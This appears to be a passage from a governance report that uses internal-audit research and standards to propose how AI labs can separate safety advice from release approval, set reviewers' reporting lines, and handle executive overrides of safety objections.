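| Auditors thought a colleague who had helped run risk management would be less likely to report its failure (de Zwaan and colleagues). | Strongly | An approver also makes decisions about risk, and may have to report that one of their own approvals was wrong. |
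| Many heads of audit said that someone had told them to omit or change a finding (FM magazine). | Strongly | Boeing's representatives reported undue pressure too, and refusing a release usually costs a company more than a critical audit report. |
| Controllers who worked for a unit's own managers were more likely to adjust reports in its favour (Bakker). | Strongly | The shuttle programme paid for its own safety checks, and Boeing's managers could influence representatives' pay. |
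| Controllers with a stronger duty to head office had more role conflict, which went with more misreporting (Maas and Matějka). | Weakly | Boeing's representatives also blamed a dual role for pressure, but an approver can refuse openly, which most controllers could not. |
| Internal auditors' judgments favoured the buyer or seller they advised (Ahlawat and Lowe). | Weakly | Safety staff may take the builders' side, but a release is not a negotiation, and their beliefs about AI may pull them the other way. |
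| Controllers with more influence managed earnings less (Bouwens). | Weakly | A vote gives an approver influence, but NASA's safety office had a signature and still depended on the programme's analysis. |
| An auditor should not assess an activity they were responsible for in the past 12 months (the IIA). | Weakly | The reason for the rule applies, but a lab may release several models in that time and have nobody else able to judge them. |
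| Auditors stay objective when companies restrict them to advising (Nair and colleagues). | Not at all | An approver makes the decision as well as giving advice. |

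## Choose how to separate advice from approval

A lab can separate advice from approval in several ways. But advisers learn things about a model that inspectors often miss, so if the lab separates the two jobs too strictly, its approvers may be unbiased but badly informed.

### What a team gains by doing both jobs

People who advise a project hear about problems early. Brady's *Striking an Optimal Balance Between Assurance and Consulting Services* draws on interviews with heads of internal audit who do both. Most of them spent 20 to 25% of their team's time on consulting. Brady points out that auditors are especially useful before a new computer system goes live, because adding controls afterwards is expensive. One head of audit found "more openness" in consulting conversations than in ordinary audits, where managers wait to see what the auditors will report.

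A safety adviser has the same advantages. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch in March that nobody has tested a model's filter in Turkish. The adviser can then get the filter fixed before the launch in May. An inspector who arrives in May may never hear about the problem, because the engineer will answer only the questions on the inspector's list.

One of Brady's interviewees estimated that consulting on a new system had cut the hours needed to audit it later by 33%. The shorter audit was not necessarily better. The auditors may have saved time because they already understood the system, or because they didn't recheck the parts they had advised on.

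Managers seem to value auditors who also advise. Betti, DeSimone and Gray (2022), in *The impacts of the use of data analytics*, gave 120 managers in the United States a case about a fictional retailer. Its internal auditors either did only assurance or split their time equally between assurance and consulting. Managers expected more relevant recommendations from auditors who also consulted (8.63 against 7.88 on a scale from 0 to 10). They also expected better working relationships (7.57 against 6.70), although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

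The managers rated both groups about equally objective (7.20 with consulting and 7.32 without). This is weak evidence that the auditors would be objective, since managers have little reason to complain about an auditor who is too lenient with them.

A good record as a checker can make someone's advice more persuasive. In an experiment with 103 MBA students, *Internal auditors' reputation and managers' reliance decision* (Tang, Yang and Gan, 2017) found that participants relied more on internal auditors' consulting recommendations when the auditors had a good reputation for assurance. Builders at a lab might likewise listen to someone whose tests have caught real flaws, so a lab that never lets its best testers advise would lose some of that influence. But the influence came from the auditors' reputation, which a tester can build without having a vote on the release.

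There is also some evidence that projects go better when controllers take part. In *Controller involvement in a project management setting*, Malagueño, Gomez-Conde and colleagues (2021) surveyed 59 project leaders at German and Swiss engineering and financial services companies. The leaders described how much controllers took part in their projects, how well the projects were managed and how they turned out.

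Where controllers were more involved, leaders reported clearer plans, better organisation and better handling of limits on time, cost and quality, all of which were associated with better results. Overall, a rise of one standard deviation in controllers' involvement was associated with a rise of 0.38 standard deviations in project performance. The handling of time, cost and quality accounted for more than half of this association.

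Risk management was the exception because it had no clear link with project performance, even though leaders who involved controllers more also reported better risk management. Malagueño and colleagues suggest that risks are harder to manage in very uncertain projects and that strict risk targets may discourage people from trying new ideas.

In the survey, a project did well if it finished, met its specifications and kept to its schedule, so a controller who delayed a project to deal with a serious danger could have made it look less successful. The survey supports using controllers as advisers, but it is little help in deciding whether they should also be gatekeepers. The sample was small, the leaders were rating their own projects, and leaders who run projects well may simply be more willing to invite controllers in.

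Auditors who mostly advise may also lose the trust of outsiders. For *The effect of the internal audit function's perceived assurance versus advisory purpose*, Barr-Pulliam, Eulerich and Ratzinger-Sakel (2024) surveyed heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, as well as external auditors. Both groups reported that external auditors relied less on internal audit teams that mainly advised than on teams that mainly did assurance or balanced the two. A team may therefore be able to advise a fair amount before outsiders start to discount its work.

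These are good reasons to keep advisers and approvers in contact, but weaker reasons to make them the same people, because an approver can learn what an adviser knows by talking to the adviser or reading their notes.

### An experiment on combined and separate roles

Researchers have disagreed about how much harm the dual role does. *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality* (Barr-Pulliam, 2019) summarises three earlier experiments. In Plumlee's experiment, internal auditors designed a set of controls and then reviewed either their own design or someone else's. Those who reviewed their own rated the controls as stronger and control failures as less serious. Church and Schneider, however, found that helping with a design had no significant effect on auditors' later work. Brody and Kaplan (1996) found that auditors who had made an initial budget decision tended to stand by it, even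 when new information gave them reason to change it.

Barr-Pulliam then tested whether separating the roles across a whole department would make auditors more willing to report a manager. In the study, 188 practising internal auditors with an average of 12 years' experience each played an audit manager at a fictional furniture manufacturer. Halfway through the year, one division was on course to miss its profit target, which would cost the vice president in charge an annual bonus. The vice president could still reach the target by manipulating the division's results. The next audit would reveal the manipulation, and the participant would then have to decide whether to include it in the audit report. Reporting it would probably cost the vice president the bonus.

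The experiment had a two-by-two design, which means that Barr-Pulliam varied two things and compared all four combinations:

- **Roles.** The audit department had either separate or combined assurance and consulting functions.
- **Frequency.** The department either audited the division continuously with automated software or audited it once every three years.

Barr-Pulliam also had each participant read about one of two kinds of manipulation. Some read about accruals, which are accounting entries that record income or costs before any cash changes hands. The division had set aside money for 50% of the invoices that were more than 90 days overdue, and the vice president could cut this to 25%, although past payments did not clearly support the lower figure. Other participants read about real activities, meaning a change in what the business does, in which the vice president could cut advertising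 spending.

The table gives the share of participants who said they would report the manipulation.

| Roles | Audits | All participants | Accruals | Real activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Continuous | 73% | 52% | 96% |
| Separate | Every three years | 67% | 50% | 86% |
| Combined | Continuous | 66% | 44% | 91% |
| Combined | Every three years | 48% | 40% | 59% |

Overall, about 70% of the auditors in departments with separate roles would have reported the vice president, compared with 57% in departments with combined roles. This difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.053). When Barr-Pulliam analysed the two kinds of manipulation individually, separating the roles had a significant effect on reporting for real activities manipulation but not for accruals manipulation.

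One possible explanation is that separation helps less when the facts are open to argument. An auditor who doesn't want to report a changed estimate for unpaid invoices can tell themselves the new figure might be right. Another explanation, which Barr-Pulliam offers, is that internal auditors know the company's operations well and may leave accounting estimates to the external auditors.

Both explanations should concern labs. Deciding whether a filter misses too many dangerous questions takes judgment, much like the estimate for unpaid invoices. If separation does little to improve such judgments, the lab will also need a second opinion on them. If auditors stay quiet about matters they think belong to someone else, splitting safety staff into two teams could leave some questions unraised because each team expects the other to raise them. The lab should therefore write down which team is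 responsible for each judgment.

But the results for accruals and real activities may be less different than they look. Separation raised reporting by about 9 percentage points for accruals and 16 for real activities. The statistical estimates of its effect were also fairly close, at 0.94 and 1.22. With fewer than 100 people in each half of the experiment, the same true effect could easily be significant in one half and not in the other. Barr-Pulliam had not predicted any difference between accruals and real activities.

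Participants also rated how likely the vice president was to manipulate the results, from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). They thought manipulation less likely when the audit department had separate roles (6.25 against 6.96) and when it audited continuously (5.85 against 7.35). Separation had a significant effect on these ratings for accruals but not for real activities. This is the reverse of the pattern for reporting, so no simple account of when separation works fits both sets of answers.

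More frequent checking might partly make up for a lack of separation. Among participants who read about real activities, 91% of those with combined roles and continuous audits would have reported the vice president, compared with 86% of those with separate roles and audits every three years. Among those who read about accruals, continuous auditing made no significant difference to reporting. A lab with too few staff for two teams could run automated safety tests throughout a model's development and keep every result where the builders and advisers cannot edit it.

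The experiment did not test self-review directly, because none of the participants had given advice that they might want to defend. Barr-Pulliam varied the roles with a single sentence about the department, which may have worked by reminding auditors of their duty to report. At a real lab, separation could help more than it did in the experiment, because it would also keep people from judging their own advice, or it could help less, because a real vice president can argue, plead or threaten.

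### What auditors must do after giving advice

The *Global Internal Audit Standards* took effect on 9 January 2025, according to PEMPAL's *Guidance on the Advisory Role of Internal Audit in the Public Sector*. The IIA's requirements before an assessment depend on what the auditors did earlier. The safety-team examples in this table are illustrations.

| Earlier involvement | What the IIA requires | Equivalent in a safety team |
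|---|---|---|
| An auditor was responsible for the activity. | The auditor must not assess it. The presumption of impaired objectivity lasts 12 months. | An engineer who ran the filter project does not review the filter. |
| The audit team gave advice on the activity. | The head of audit must check the advice and choose staff accordingly. | The head of safety checks what each adviser recommended before choosing the reviewers. |
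| The head of audit is responsible for the activity. | Someone independent, outside the audit team, must oversee the assessment. | The head of safety runs the monitoring system, so someone from outside the safety team oversees its review. |
| The head of audit temporarily managed the activity. | An independent third party must provide the assurance during that time and for 12 months afterwards. | The head of safety stood in as project lead, so outsiders review that project for the next year. |

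An auditor who finds a threat to their own objectivity must tell the head of audit or a supervisor. If the threat is unavoidable, the IIA suggests replacing the auditor, postponing the work, changing its scope or hiring an outside firm to do or supervise it. If the problem is discovered only after the assessment, the head of audit must discuss it with the managers concerned, the board and anyone else affected. A lab could adopt the same rule for release sign-offs, so that someone would re-examine an approval if one of the approvers turned out to have advised on the model without declaring it.

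The IIA notes that after a head of audit has temporarily managed something, others may doubt that person's objectivity for more than twelve months. It advises heads of audit in this position to discuss with the board whether a year is enough.

The rules also depend on the difference between advice and responsibility, which is easy to blur. One head of audit told Brady that when a manager asks for help drafting a policy, the auditors give examples of what they would expect to find in it, but will neither write it nor sign off on it. Brady says that the manager often then drafts the policy and the same auditors suggest improvements. After three rounds of suggestions, much of the policy may be the auditors' work.

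Safety staff can cross this line without meaning to. If the builders adopt everything an engineer recommends, the engineer has in effect designed the safeguard, even if the work counts as advice under the rules. A lab should therefore check how the builders used the advice, and apply the 12-month rule to anyone whose advice determined the design.

### Five ways to separate the jobs

| Option | What it protects against | What it leaves in place | Main cost |
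|---|---|---|---|
| Different people in one team | Reviewers defending their own recommendations | Loyalty to teammates, and a shared manager | Some duplicated work |
| Separate teams | Loyalty to teammates as well, and a shared manager if the teams report to different people | Pressure from the managers above both teams | More staff, and less contact between reviewers and builders |
| A cooling-off period | Recent involvement with a project | Attachment to a safeguard that is still in use | Fewer people available to review |
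| Advice limited to explaining the criteria | Reviewers designing what they later judge | Sympathy for the builders | Builders lose expert help with solutions |
| A second reviewer who gave no advice | One person's bias deciding the result | Deference to the first reviewer | Extra time, and another specialist |

**Different people in one team.** Having one team member advise and another review is the easiest way to avoid the bias in Plumlee's experiment, which arose when auditors reviewed their own designs. However, the reviewer may have to tell a close colleague that their filter doesn't work, and the same manager may be responsible for both the advice and the review. That manager should not be able to change the reviewer's conclusion without leaving a record.

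**Separate teams.** Barr-Pulliam's borderline results give this option some support. However, some Boeing engineers became reluctant to discuss compliance after the company separated its FAA representatives, which is a reason to plan for the drawbacks. A lab can reduce this problem by writing down what reviewers may still do. For example, they might read design documents, attend meetings and ask questions from the start, but not propose solutions.

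With a **cooling-off period**, the lab sets a fixed time during which advisers may not review work they were involved in. Some heads of audit interviewed for Brady's report wait 12 months before letting staff audit a department they have consulted for, which is stricter than the IIA requires for advice.

A one-year wait may suit a company that audits each department annually. It suits safeguards less well, because a filter can remain in use through many releases, and the engineer who recommended it may be just as attached to it after 13 months. A better rule would bar people from reviewing any safeguard they recommended for as long as it is in use.

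**Reviewers could limit their advice to explaining the criteria.** They could tell the builders that a filter may miss at most 2% of dangerous questions and that theirs misses 4%, but they would not suggest how to fix it. The builders would know what to aim for, and the reviewers would have no design of their own to defend.

This works only if the criteria are exact. While a lab's thresholds are still vague, a reviewer who explains them has to decide what they require, and may become attached to that interpretation. Builders who know the test in detail may also improve the model's score without making it safer, so the reviewers should keep some of the test questions secret.

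**A lab could also require approval from a second reviewer who gave no advice.** Malagueño and colleagues asked the project leaders in their German and Swiss survey about a similar rule, the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to approve certain actions. They counted the rule as one sign of a well-defined project but did not test its effect separately, so the survey does not show how much a second reviewer would help a lab.

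A second reviewer who reads only the first reviewer's summary will probably agree with it, especially if the first reviewer is the lab's leading expert. The second reviewer should instead get the raw test results and write down a conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's. The lab also has to decide in advance what happens if the two disagree, or the more senior reviewer will usually win.

A lab can combine these options, and most combinations require few resources. The cooling-off period is the option most likely to fail for lack of staff.

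### A lab with twelve qualified staff

Imagine a lab with 12 people qualified to advise on a model's safety or review it. The lab releases a model every two months, and each model needs four advisers. The lab chooses new advisers each time so that they don't grow too close to the builders. It also bars advisers from reviewing any model for 12 months after the release they advised on.

In January, four people advise and the other eight can review. In March, four of those eight advise. The January advisers are still barred from reviewing, so only four reviewers remain. In May, the last four advise, and nobody can review the model.

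The shortage is permanent because the lab has to use the January advisers again in July, which restarts their 12-month bar. Each group advises every six months, so none ever goes a year without advising.

For a bar that lasts a whole number of release cycles, the number of eligible reviewers eventually settles at:

eligible reviewers = total staff − advisers per release × (length of the bar ÷ time between releases)

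If the answer is negative, nobody is eligible. For this lab, the answer is 12 − 4 × (12 ÷ 2) = −12. The lab would need 28 qualified people to have just four reviewers for every release.

The table compares other arrangements. In the row on safeguards, each model has four safeguards and each adviser works on one. People advising on the current model cannot review any part of it, but past advisers are barred only from reviewing the safeguard they advised on.

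| Arrangement | January | March | May and later | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New advisers each time, 12-month bar | 8 | 4 | 0 | Nobody can review |
| New advisers each time, 6-month bar | 8 | 4 | 0 | Nobody can review |
| New advisers each time, 4-month bar | 8 | 4 | 4 | People soon review models that still contain safeguards they recommended |
| New advisers each time, 2-month bar | 8 | 8 | 8 | People may review the very next model after the one they advised on |
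| New advisers each time, 12-month bar for each safeguard | 8 | 7 | 6 | Reviewers must understand safeguards outside their own specialty |
| 12-month bar plus four borrowed reviewers | 12 | 8 | 4 | From May, all the reviewers are borrowed |
| Fixed groups of four advisers and eight reviewers | 8 | 8 | 8 | Reviewers lose touch with the work |

Halving the bar to six months would not help, because each group would have to advise again on the day its bar ended. A four-month bar would leave four reviewers, but each group would advise on one release, sit out the next and review the one after that. If the builders were still using the same filter, its designers would review it four months after recommending it.

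Barring staff only from reviewing the safeguards they advised on looks much better, because at least six people could review each one. That number may be misleading, though. If three of the 12 staff specialise in filters, all three will have advised on the filter by May, and the six people still allowed to review it will know less about filters. Reviewers would also have to judge how well the safeguards work together, which is difficult without forming a view of the one they advised on.

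The lab could borrow reviewers from another part of the company, a university or an outside assessor. Four of them would solve the shortage if they never advised. But with a release every two months, they would be reviewing almost constantly, and after a year they might know the builders as well as the permanent staff do. They would also need time to learn the lab's systems and permission to see its secrets. Outside assessors need cooling-off rules of their own, because they may have worked for the lab before or hope to work for it later.

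Fixed groups avoid the shortage without borrowing anyone. Four people always advise and eight always review, so no reviewer is ever barred. However, the reviewers, like Sathe's independent controllers, may hear about decisions too late and understand less about each new model. The four advisers work with the same builders on every release and may come to share the builders' view of the launch.

A slow exchange between the groups would reduce both problems. Each year, one adviser could stop advising and one reviewer could take their place. The former adviser would spend the 12-month bar on other work, such as research or building new tests, and then become a reviewer. At any time the lab would have four advisers, seven reviewers and one person between the two roles. Each year the reviewers would gain a colleague who knew from experience how the builders work.

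This is probably the best arrangement for a lab of this size. The reviewers should be able to read the advisers' notes and run their own tests from the start of a project. Former advisers should never review a safeguard they recommended if it is still in use. With seven reviewers, the lab can also have two of them rate each serious flaw independently.

A lab with only three qualified people could not do this. It would do better to limit its reviewers' advice to explaining the criteria, and to spend what it can on borrowing a second reviewer to check for flaws the first is inclined to accept.

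## Decide whom the approver answers to and who may overrule it

Even if a lab puts its reviewers in a separate team and keeps them from reviewing safeguards they recommended, the head of research may still set their pay. The lab must also decide who can dismiss an approver and what happens when the approver refuses to approve a model that the chief executive wants to launch.

### The auditor's two reporting lines

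Internal auditors criticise managers who could retaliate, so companies usually protect them by giving the head of audit two reporting lines. The functional line runs to the board and covers the substance of the job, such as what to audit and what the auditors found. The administrative line usually runs to a senior manager and covers matters such as expenses and personnel paperwork. The IIA recommends that this manager be the chief executive, so that the head of audit has enough standing to challenge other executives.

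The IIA's current standards divide the main powers like this:

| Matter | Board | Senior managers |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing or removing the head of audit | Authorises it | Give their views |
| The head of audit's pay and performance rating | Gives its views | Decide |
| Audit plan and budget | Approves them | Give their views |
| Disagreement over a finding | Hears the facts and may intervene | Give their side |

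The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Two-way Mapping* (2024), which compares the 2017 standards with the new ones, shows that the board now has less say over the head of audit's pay. The 2017 standards listed approving that pay as an example of what a board does when the head of audit reports to it. Now the board only gives its views, so a chief executive could cut the pay of a head of audit whom the board refuses to dismiss. A lab that borrows the audit model would do better to follow the 2017 standards and have its board approve the approver's pay.

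Some smaller audit rules would also help a lab. The board should meet the head of audit without managers present at least once a year, and the IIA regards quarterly meetings as leading practice. If the post falls vacant, the board should appoint an interim head. Without such a rule, a lab could avoid having an approver by leaving the job empty.

The IIA also warns auditors not to review a department run by their own boss. Its example is a head of audit who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which that officer oversees. A head of safety has the same problem if they report to the head of research and rule on models that the research department built.

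This arrangement depends on a board that is independent of the head of the organisation. Where a company has no governing body, the IIA lets "board" mean whoever is in charge. That can be the head of the organisation, in which case both reporting lines lead to the same person. Much the same could happen in a company with a board if its founder picks all the directors.

### How often companies fall short

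Morrison (2026), in *Internal Audit Function*, summarises a late-2025 survey of 373 heads of audit, mostly at companies based in the United States. Most had a functional line directly to the board, usually through its audit committee, but their administrative lines varied considerably. In the previous edition of the survey, only 35% reported administratively to the chief executive. Internal Auditor's *What Lies Beneath the Pulse* calls this "not good enough", although the IIA accepts reporting to another senior officer if the company adds safeguards.

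In *A critical analysis of the independence of the internal audit function*, Christopher, Sarens and Leung (2009) surveyed Australian heads of audit and compared their answers with recommended practice. Some heads of audit did not report functionally to the audit committee, and some committees shared the power to appoint, dismiss and evaluate them. At some companies, the chief executive or chief financial officer approved the audit budget and contributed to the audit plan. Christopher and colleagues also counted it as a threat to independence when some or all committee members lacked an accounting qualification. For a lab, the equivalent would be a board committee on which nobody can follow a safety report without help from the people who want to launch the model.

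A reporting line does not stop managers from pressuring auditors. In the 2015 survey, many heads of audit said someone had told them to change a finding. Some were also told they would lose their jobs, and others took budget or staff cuts as a hint, FM magazine reported. In the same survey, 32% said they had received requests to examine areas of little risk because an executive wanted to look into someone's conduct or get back at them. Larry Rittenberg, who co-wrote the study, said ineffective audit committees were sometimes to blame.

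Cutting a budget is a convenient way to pressure auditors because budget cuts are common. The Internal Audit Foundation's *North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) found that 19% of audit teams had their budgets cut in 2025, up from 11% the year before. Most of these cuts probably had nothing to do with unwelcome findings, but an auditor whose budget shrinks after a harsh report cannot easily tell whether the report was the reason. A lab's board should therefore approve the safety team's headcount and computing time as well as its leader's appointment.

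### Auditors who report to the board and still favour managers

An auditor who reports to the board might be expected to speak more freely. In several experiments, auditors did not.

In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) tested how reporting lines affected 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors felt more personally threatened when reporting a high risk of fraud to the audit committee than to management, so they gave the committee lower estimates of the risk.

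Norman and colleagues concluded that the committee can itself threaten auditors' independence. Part of the threat may come from managers. A manager who hears about a fraud risk from an auditor can fix it quietly, but if the auditor tells the committee, the manager has to explain it and could be dismissed by the committee. The manager will remember that the auditor reported it, and may still have a say over the auditor's pay.

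The researchers also had auditors judge the components of fraud risk separately, but this did not bring the expected benefits. A lab should not count on a more detailed report form to make a nervous reviewer more candid.

Auditors' career plans further complicate the choice of whom they should answer to. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground, where future managers spend a few years before moving on. *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018) gave 79 experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry a case about a major investment that management favoured and the audit committee did not. The study varied whether the audit team was a training ground and whether the auditors, acting as consultants, reported to management or to the committee. Participants rated the business risks and then made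 a recommendation.

Auditors in teams that were training grounds gave recommendations closer to what management wanted. Their risk ratings were also closer to management's view when they reported to management instead of the committee. In other teams, the reporting line made no significant difference to the ratings.

Auditors who reported to the committee recommended the investment more favourably than those who reported to management, even though the committee was the body with doubts. Reporting to the committee was associated with more independent risk ratings among future managers, but with recommendations that suited management better across the experiment as a whole. Directors who read only a safety team's recommendation could therefore miss a concern that its ratings still show. They should receive both, along with the test results.

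Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised when the internal audit function*, had already found a similar effect of career plans. They asked 74 internal auditors to decide whether to resist managers who wanted to record sales as income too aggressively. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with the managers. Giving the audit committee more power, which according to Hoos and colleagues meant control over which auditors won promotion to senior management, made the auditors even less objective. Perhaps the auditors thought that directors, too, would prefer a candidate who got on well with executives.

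These results are uncertain. Koonce (2013), in *Discussion of ‘Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised’*, questioned whether the 2013 experiment captured how companies work and whether an experiment was the right method. Ambition builds up over years, and a few sentences about a fictional career may not reproduce it. Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, expected career auditors to be more cautious than trainee managers, but found no significant difference in how the two groups judged fraud and control risks, whether they reported to the chair of the audit committee or to the chief financial officer. This makes a large and universal effect less likely, though it does not prove that there is no effect.

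Still, this evidence gives a lab little reason to expect that reporting to the board will by itself produce franker reports. The Australian experiment about Tim likewise found no significant benefit from a closer relationship with the audit committee. The case for reporting to the board is that a reviewer whose objection has annoyed the chief executive is safer if the chief executive cannot dismiss them, which these experiments did not measure.

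### Reviewers' next jobs and company shares

Safety reviewers often have the skills to build models, so a move to a research or product team is a natural next step. A lab that encourages such moves resembles a company that uses internal audit to train future managers. Outsiders may trust its reviewers less as a result. Hoos and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which external auditors considered internal auditors less objective, and relied on them less, when the company used internal audit this way.

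The evidence is too mixed to justify banning these moves, because good engineers might refuse a reviewing job that offered no way to advance. A less restrictive rule would require reviewers to disclose when they start talking to another team about a job, and to withdraw from any decision about that team's model. The lab could also create senior posts within the safety team, so that reviewers can be promoted without joining the people they review. The 2013 experiment is a reason to be cautious about letting the board choose which reviewers become executives.

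Shares are a more direct problem. A reviewer who owns $600,000 of company shares might find a flaw in a model and expect a delayed launch to lower the share price by 3%, a loss of $18,000. If the company launches and the flaw causes a serious accident, the price might fall by 40%, and the reviewer would lose $240,000. If the reviewer puts the chance of an accident at 2%, the expected loss from launching is only $4,800. Approval is better for the reviewer's finances whenever the chance of an accident is below 7.5%, and this calculation leaves out the harm to the public.

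Few reviewers would work this out on paper, and a delay may only postpone a rise in the share price. But the example shows why a reviewer who owns shares won't necessarily be careful, even though an accident would be expensive. A lab could pay approvers in cash, or have them fix the dates of their share sales long in advance. Either might make it harder to recruit people whom other labs would pay in shares. At a minimum, no approver's bonus should depend on a launch date.

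### Three rules for disagreement

The IIA has a procedure for disputes between auditors and managers. The head of audit first discusses the disagreement with senior managers, so that the board will get an accurate account that includes the managers' view. If the dispute could stop the auditors from doing their job, the head of audit must give the board the facts, and the managers carry on while the board considers whether to step in.

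A release is different because someone has to decide whether the model stays put while the argument continues. A lab can choose among three rules:

- **Advice only.** The safety team gives its opinion and executives decide.
- **Recorded override.** The safety team can block a release unless executives overrule it in writing and notify the board.
- **Board release.** The safety team can block a release, and only the board can lift the block.

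OpenAI's published rules are close to advice-only, though its board can reverse a decision. Anthropic's May 2025 policy didn't exactly fit any of the three, because its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision together.

Suppose a launch is due on Tuesday. On Friday the safety team finds that the filter misses 4% of dangerous questions, twice the permitted rate. If the team can only advise, the chief executive can read its note and launch on time, and the directors may never hear about it. With a recorded override, the chief executive can still launch on Tuesday, but must first sign a statement that 4% is acceptable and explain why. With board release, the directors have to meet, understand the filter and decide by Tuesday, or the launch is delayed.

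| | Advice only | Recorded override | Board release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candour** | Objecting is easy, but may come to seem pointless | Executives have to answer an objection, so they have a reason to talk the team out of it first | The team may object only when it is certain |
| **Speed** | Hours | A day or two | As long as the directors need to meet and understand the evidence |
| **Accountability** | The chief executive, if anybody kept a record | The chief executive, by name and with reasons | The directors, who probably know least about the model |

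The researchers above did not compare these rules, so the entries on candour are partly guesswork. Norman and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer might soften an objection that is bound to reach the board. That risk is greatest under board release, where every objection becomes a confrontation between executives and directors. Under the advice-only rule, a team can raise a doubt without stopping anything, but like the controllers who attended every meeting and changed nothing, it may eventually stop raising doubts.

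A board would also find it hard to approve releases at a lab's pace. According to the IIA, a head of audit can typically report at formal board meetings at least quarterly, but a lab may launch a model every two months. The board would need a small committee of directors who could meet within a day or two and had their own technical adviser. Without that adviser, the directors would have to rely on a briefing from the executives whose launch they were judging.

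For most releases, the recorded override is probably the best of the three. It leaves the decision with someone who can act quickly, and it lets others see when that person overrules the safety team. When NASA's administrator overruled the agency's safety advice and launched Discovery, people knew who had made the decision and why.

Board approval makes more sense for the few models at a lab's highest danger threshold. A week's delay matters little there compared with the possible harm, and these decisions should be rare enough for directors to prepare.

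A recorded override can easily turn into a formality, so the lab should settle some details before the first dispute:

1. **The board hears before the release.** If notice arrives afterwards, the directors can only complain. A fixed wait, such as 48 hours, gives them time to reverse the decision.
2. **The directors read the safety team's own words.** Executives can add their reply but cannot edit or summarise the objection.
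3. **The override covers one flaw in one model.** It should state what risk the chief executive is accepting and when the permission ends. NASA's old waivers show what happens when nobody reviews exceptions.
4. **An informal objection counts.** If a reviewer drops an objection after talking to an executive, the record should include the original objection and what changed the reviewer's mind.
5. **The board must approve any move against the approver.** For a year after an override, executives should need its consent to dismiss the approver, cut their pay or transfer them.

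### Should OpenAI's leadership lose its override?

In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that OpenAI "remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group." This was its first recommendation for the company. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, and OpenAI got a C, the second-highest grade.

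The institute similarly criticised Google DeepMind, finding it unclear which body there could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. It also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached danger limits. This strengthens the case for a veto, because an executive who can rewrite a promise under competitive pressure can also overrule a recommendation.

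The institute also recommended assessing the risks of internal use before staff start using a model widely. OpenAI's process now matches that recommendation, because the review it announced in November comes before wide internal use. But the advisory group still only recommends whether to release a model.

The best argument for keeping the override is that accountable executives should make the final decision. A board can dismiss a chief executive, and courts and regulators can demand an explanation. The chief executive also controls the money and staff needed to fix a safeguard. Members of an advisory group lack the power to fix the model and have little to answer for if they are wrong. If their decision were final, a chief executive could blame them for a bad launch or a needless delay.

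A veto would also turn the advisory group's advice into a management decision, which someone else would then have to check.

This argument has merit, but a chief executive can be held accountable for overruling the approver only if someone finds out, and only after the event. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models that could kill thousands of people, and dismissing the chief executive would not help the victims. Most of the people at risk are outsiders with no say over who runs the company, while the chief executive also answers to investors who want the launch.

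The recommendation also has a practical problem, because OpenAI's chief executive controls who sits on the advisory group. If the group's decisions became binding and nothing else changed, a chief executive who wanted fewer refusals could appoint more agreeable members. That would be worse than an open override in one respect, because no one would see a disagreement. A binding vote would need members whom the board appoints and only the board can remove.

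So the case for executive ownership justifies letting the chief executive decide, but not without disclosing it. For ordinary releases, OpenAI could answer most of the institute's concern by requiring a signed override and prior notice to the board. For a model at the Critical threshold, such as GPT-6 Astra, the institute has the stronger case, and only the board should be able to release a model the group has refused.

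### How the EU code divides responsibility

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a way to check whether a lab has given one team too many of these jobs. Developers who sign it agree to base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks (its most serious large-scale risks) are acceptable. They also agree to assign four kinds of responsibility for those risks. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared these commitments with what the main labs had published. The last column below is an illustration.

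| Responsibility | Who holds it under the code | Possible holder at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the company's supervisory body, or another suitable independent body | The board's safety committee, which hears about overrides |
| Ownership | People the company assigns to own the risks | The executive who launches the model and accepts the remaining risk |
| Support and monitoring | At least one member of the management body | The head of safety, whose team advises the builders and tests the model |
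| Assurance | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with help from internal and, where appropriate, external auditors | An auditor who checks the sign-offs and reports to the board |

A safety team that advises the builders belongs in the third row. If it can also approve a release, it takes over part of the second row. The code's division does not obviously forbid this, but someone else would then have to provide the assurance in the fourth row.

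Labs had also done the least to provide assurance. The institute found security audits in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, but these mainly concern whether outsiders could break in and steal a model, not whether the release decision was sound. Meta's and xAI's frameworks did not mention internal or external audit. Meta said that a leadership team would approve or halt a release but did not make clear who was on the team. xAI had risk owners but named no oversight body. The labs have since revised some of these documents.

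Signatories to the code agree to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, computing power and information. The computing power would help a reviewer who has to ask the builders for time on their chips. Signatories also agree to promote a healthy attitude to risk, for example by letting staff challenge decisions, forbidding retaliation and giving the people who assess risks some structural independence.

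None of these commitments specifies whose decision stands when the safety team and the chief executive disagree, so a signatory could adopt any of the three rules. But signatories must record their key decisions about risk and the reasons for their safety practices, keep the documents for at least ten years, and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. A chief executive who signs an override must therefore expect that a regulator may read it.

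## Test whether the approval is independent in practice

A lab's approvals may depend on the people who want the launch even if the lab puts its reviewers in a separate team, gives them a line to the board and writes an override rule. Some Boeing engineers kept answering to their old supervisors after the organisation chart showed them under new ones. Someone who is not an approver or an adviser, and does not report to either, therefore has to check how the sign-off works with real models.

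### Internal auditors

An internal audit function is the natural candidate to test whether the approval is independent. Schuett distinguishes this function from an "internal audit" in the loose sense, which is any check by a company's own staff. A safety team that reviews its own release process has done an internal audit in the loose sense, but the board learns little from it about the team's independence.

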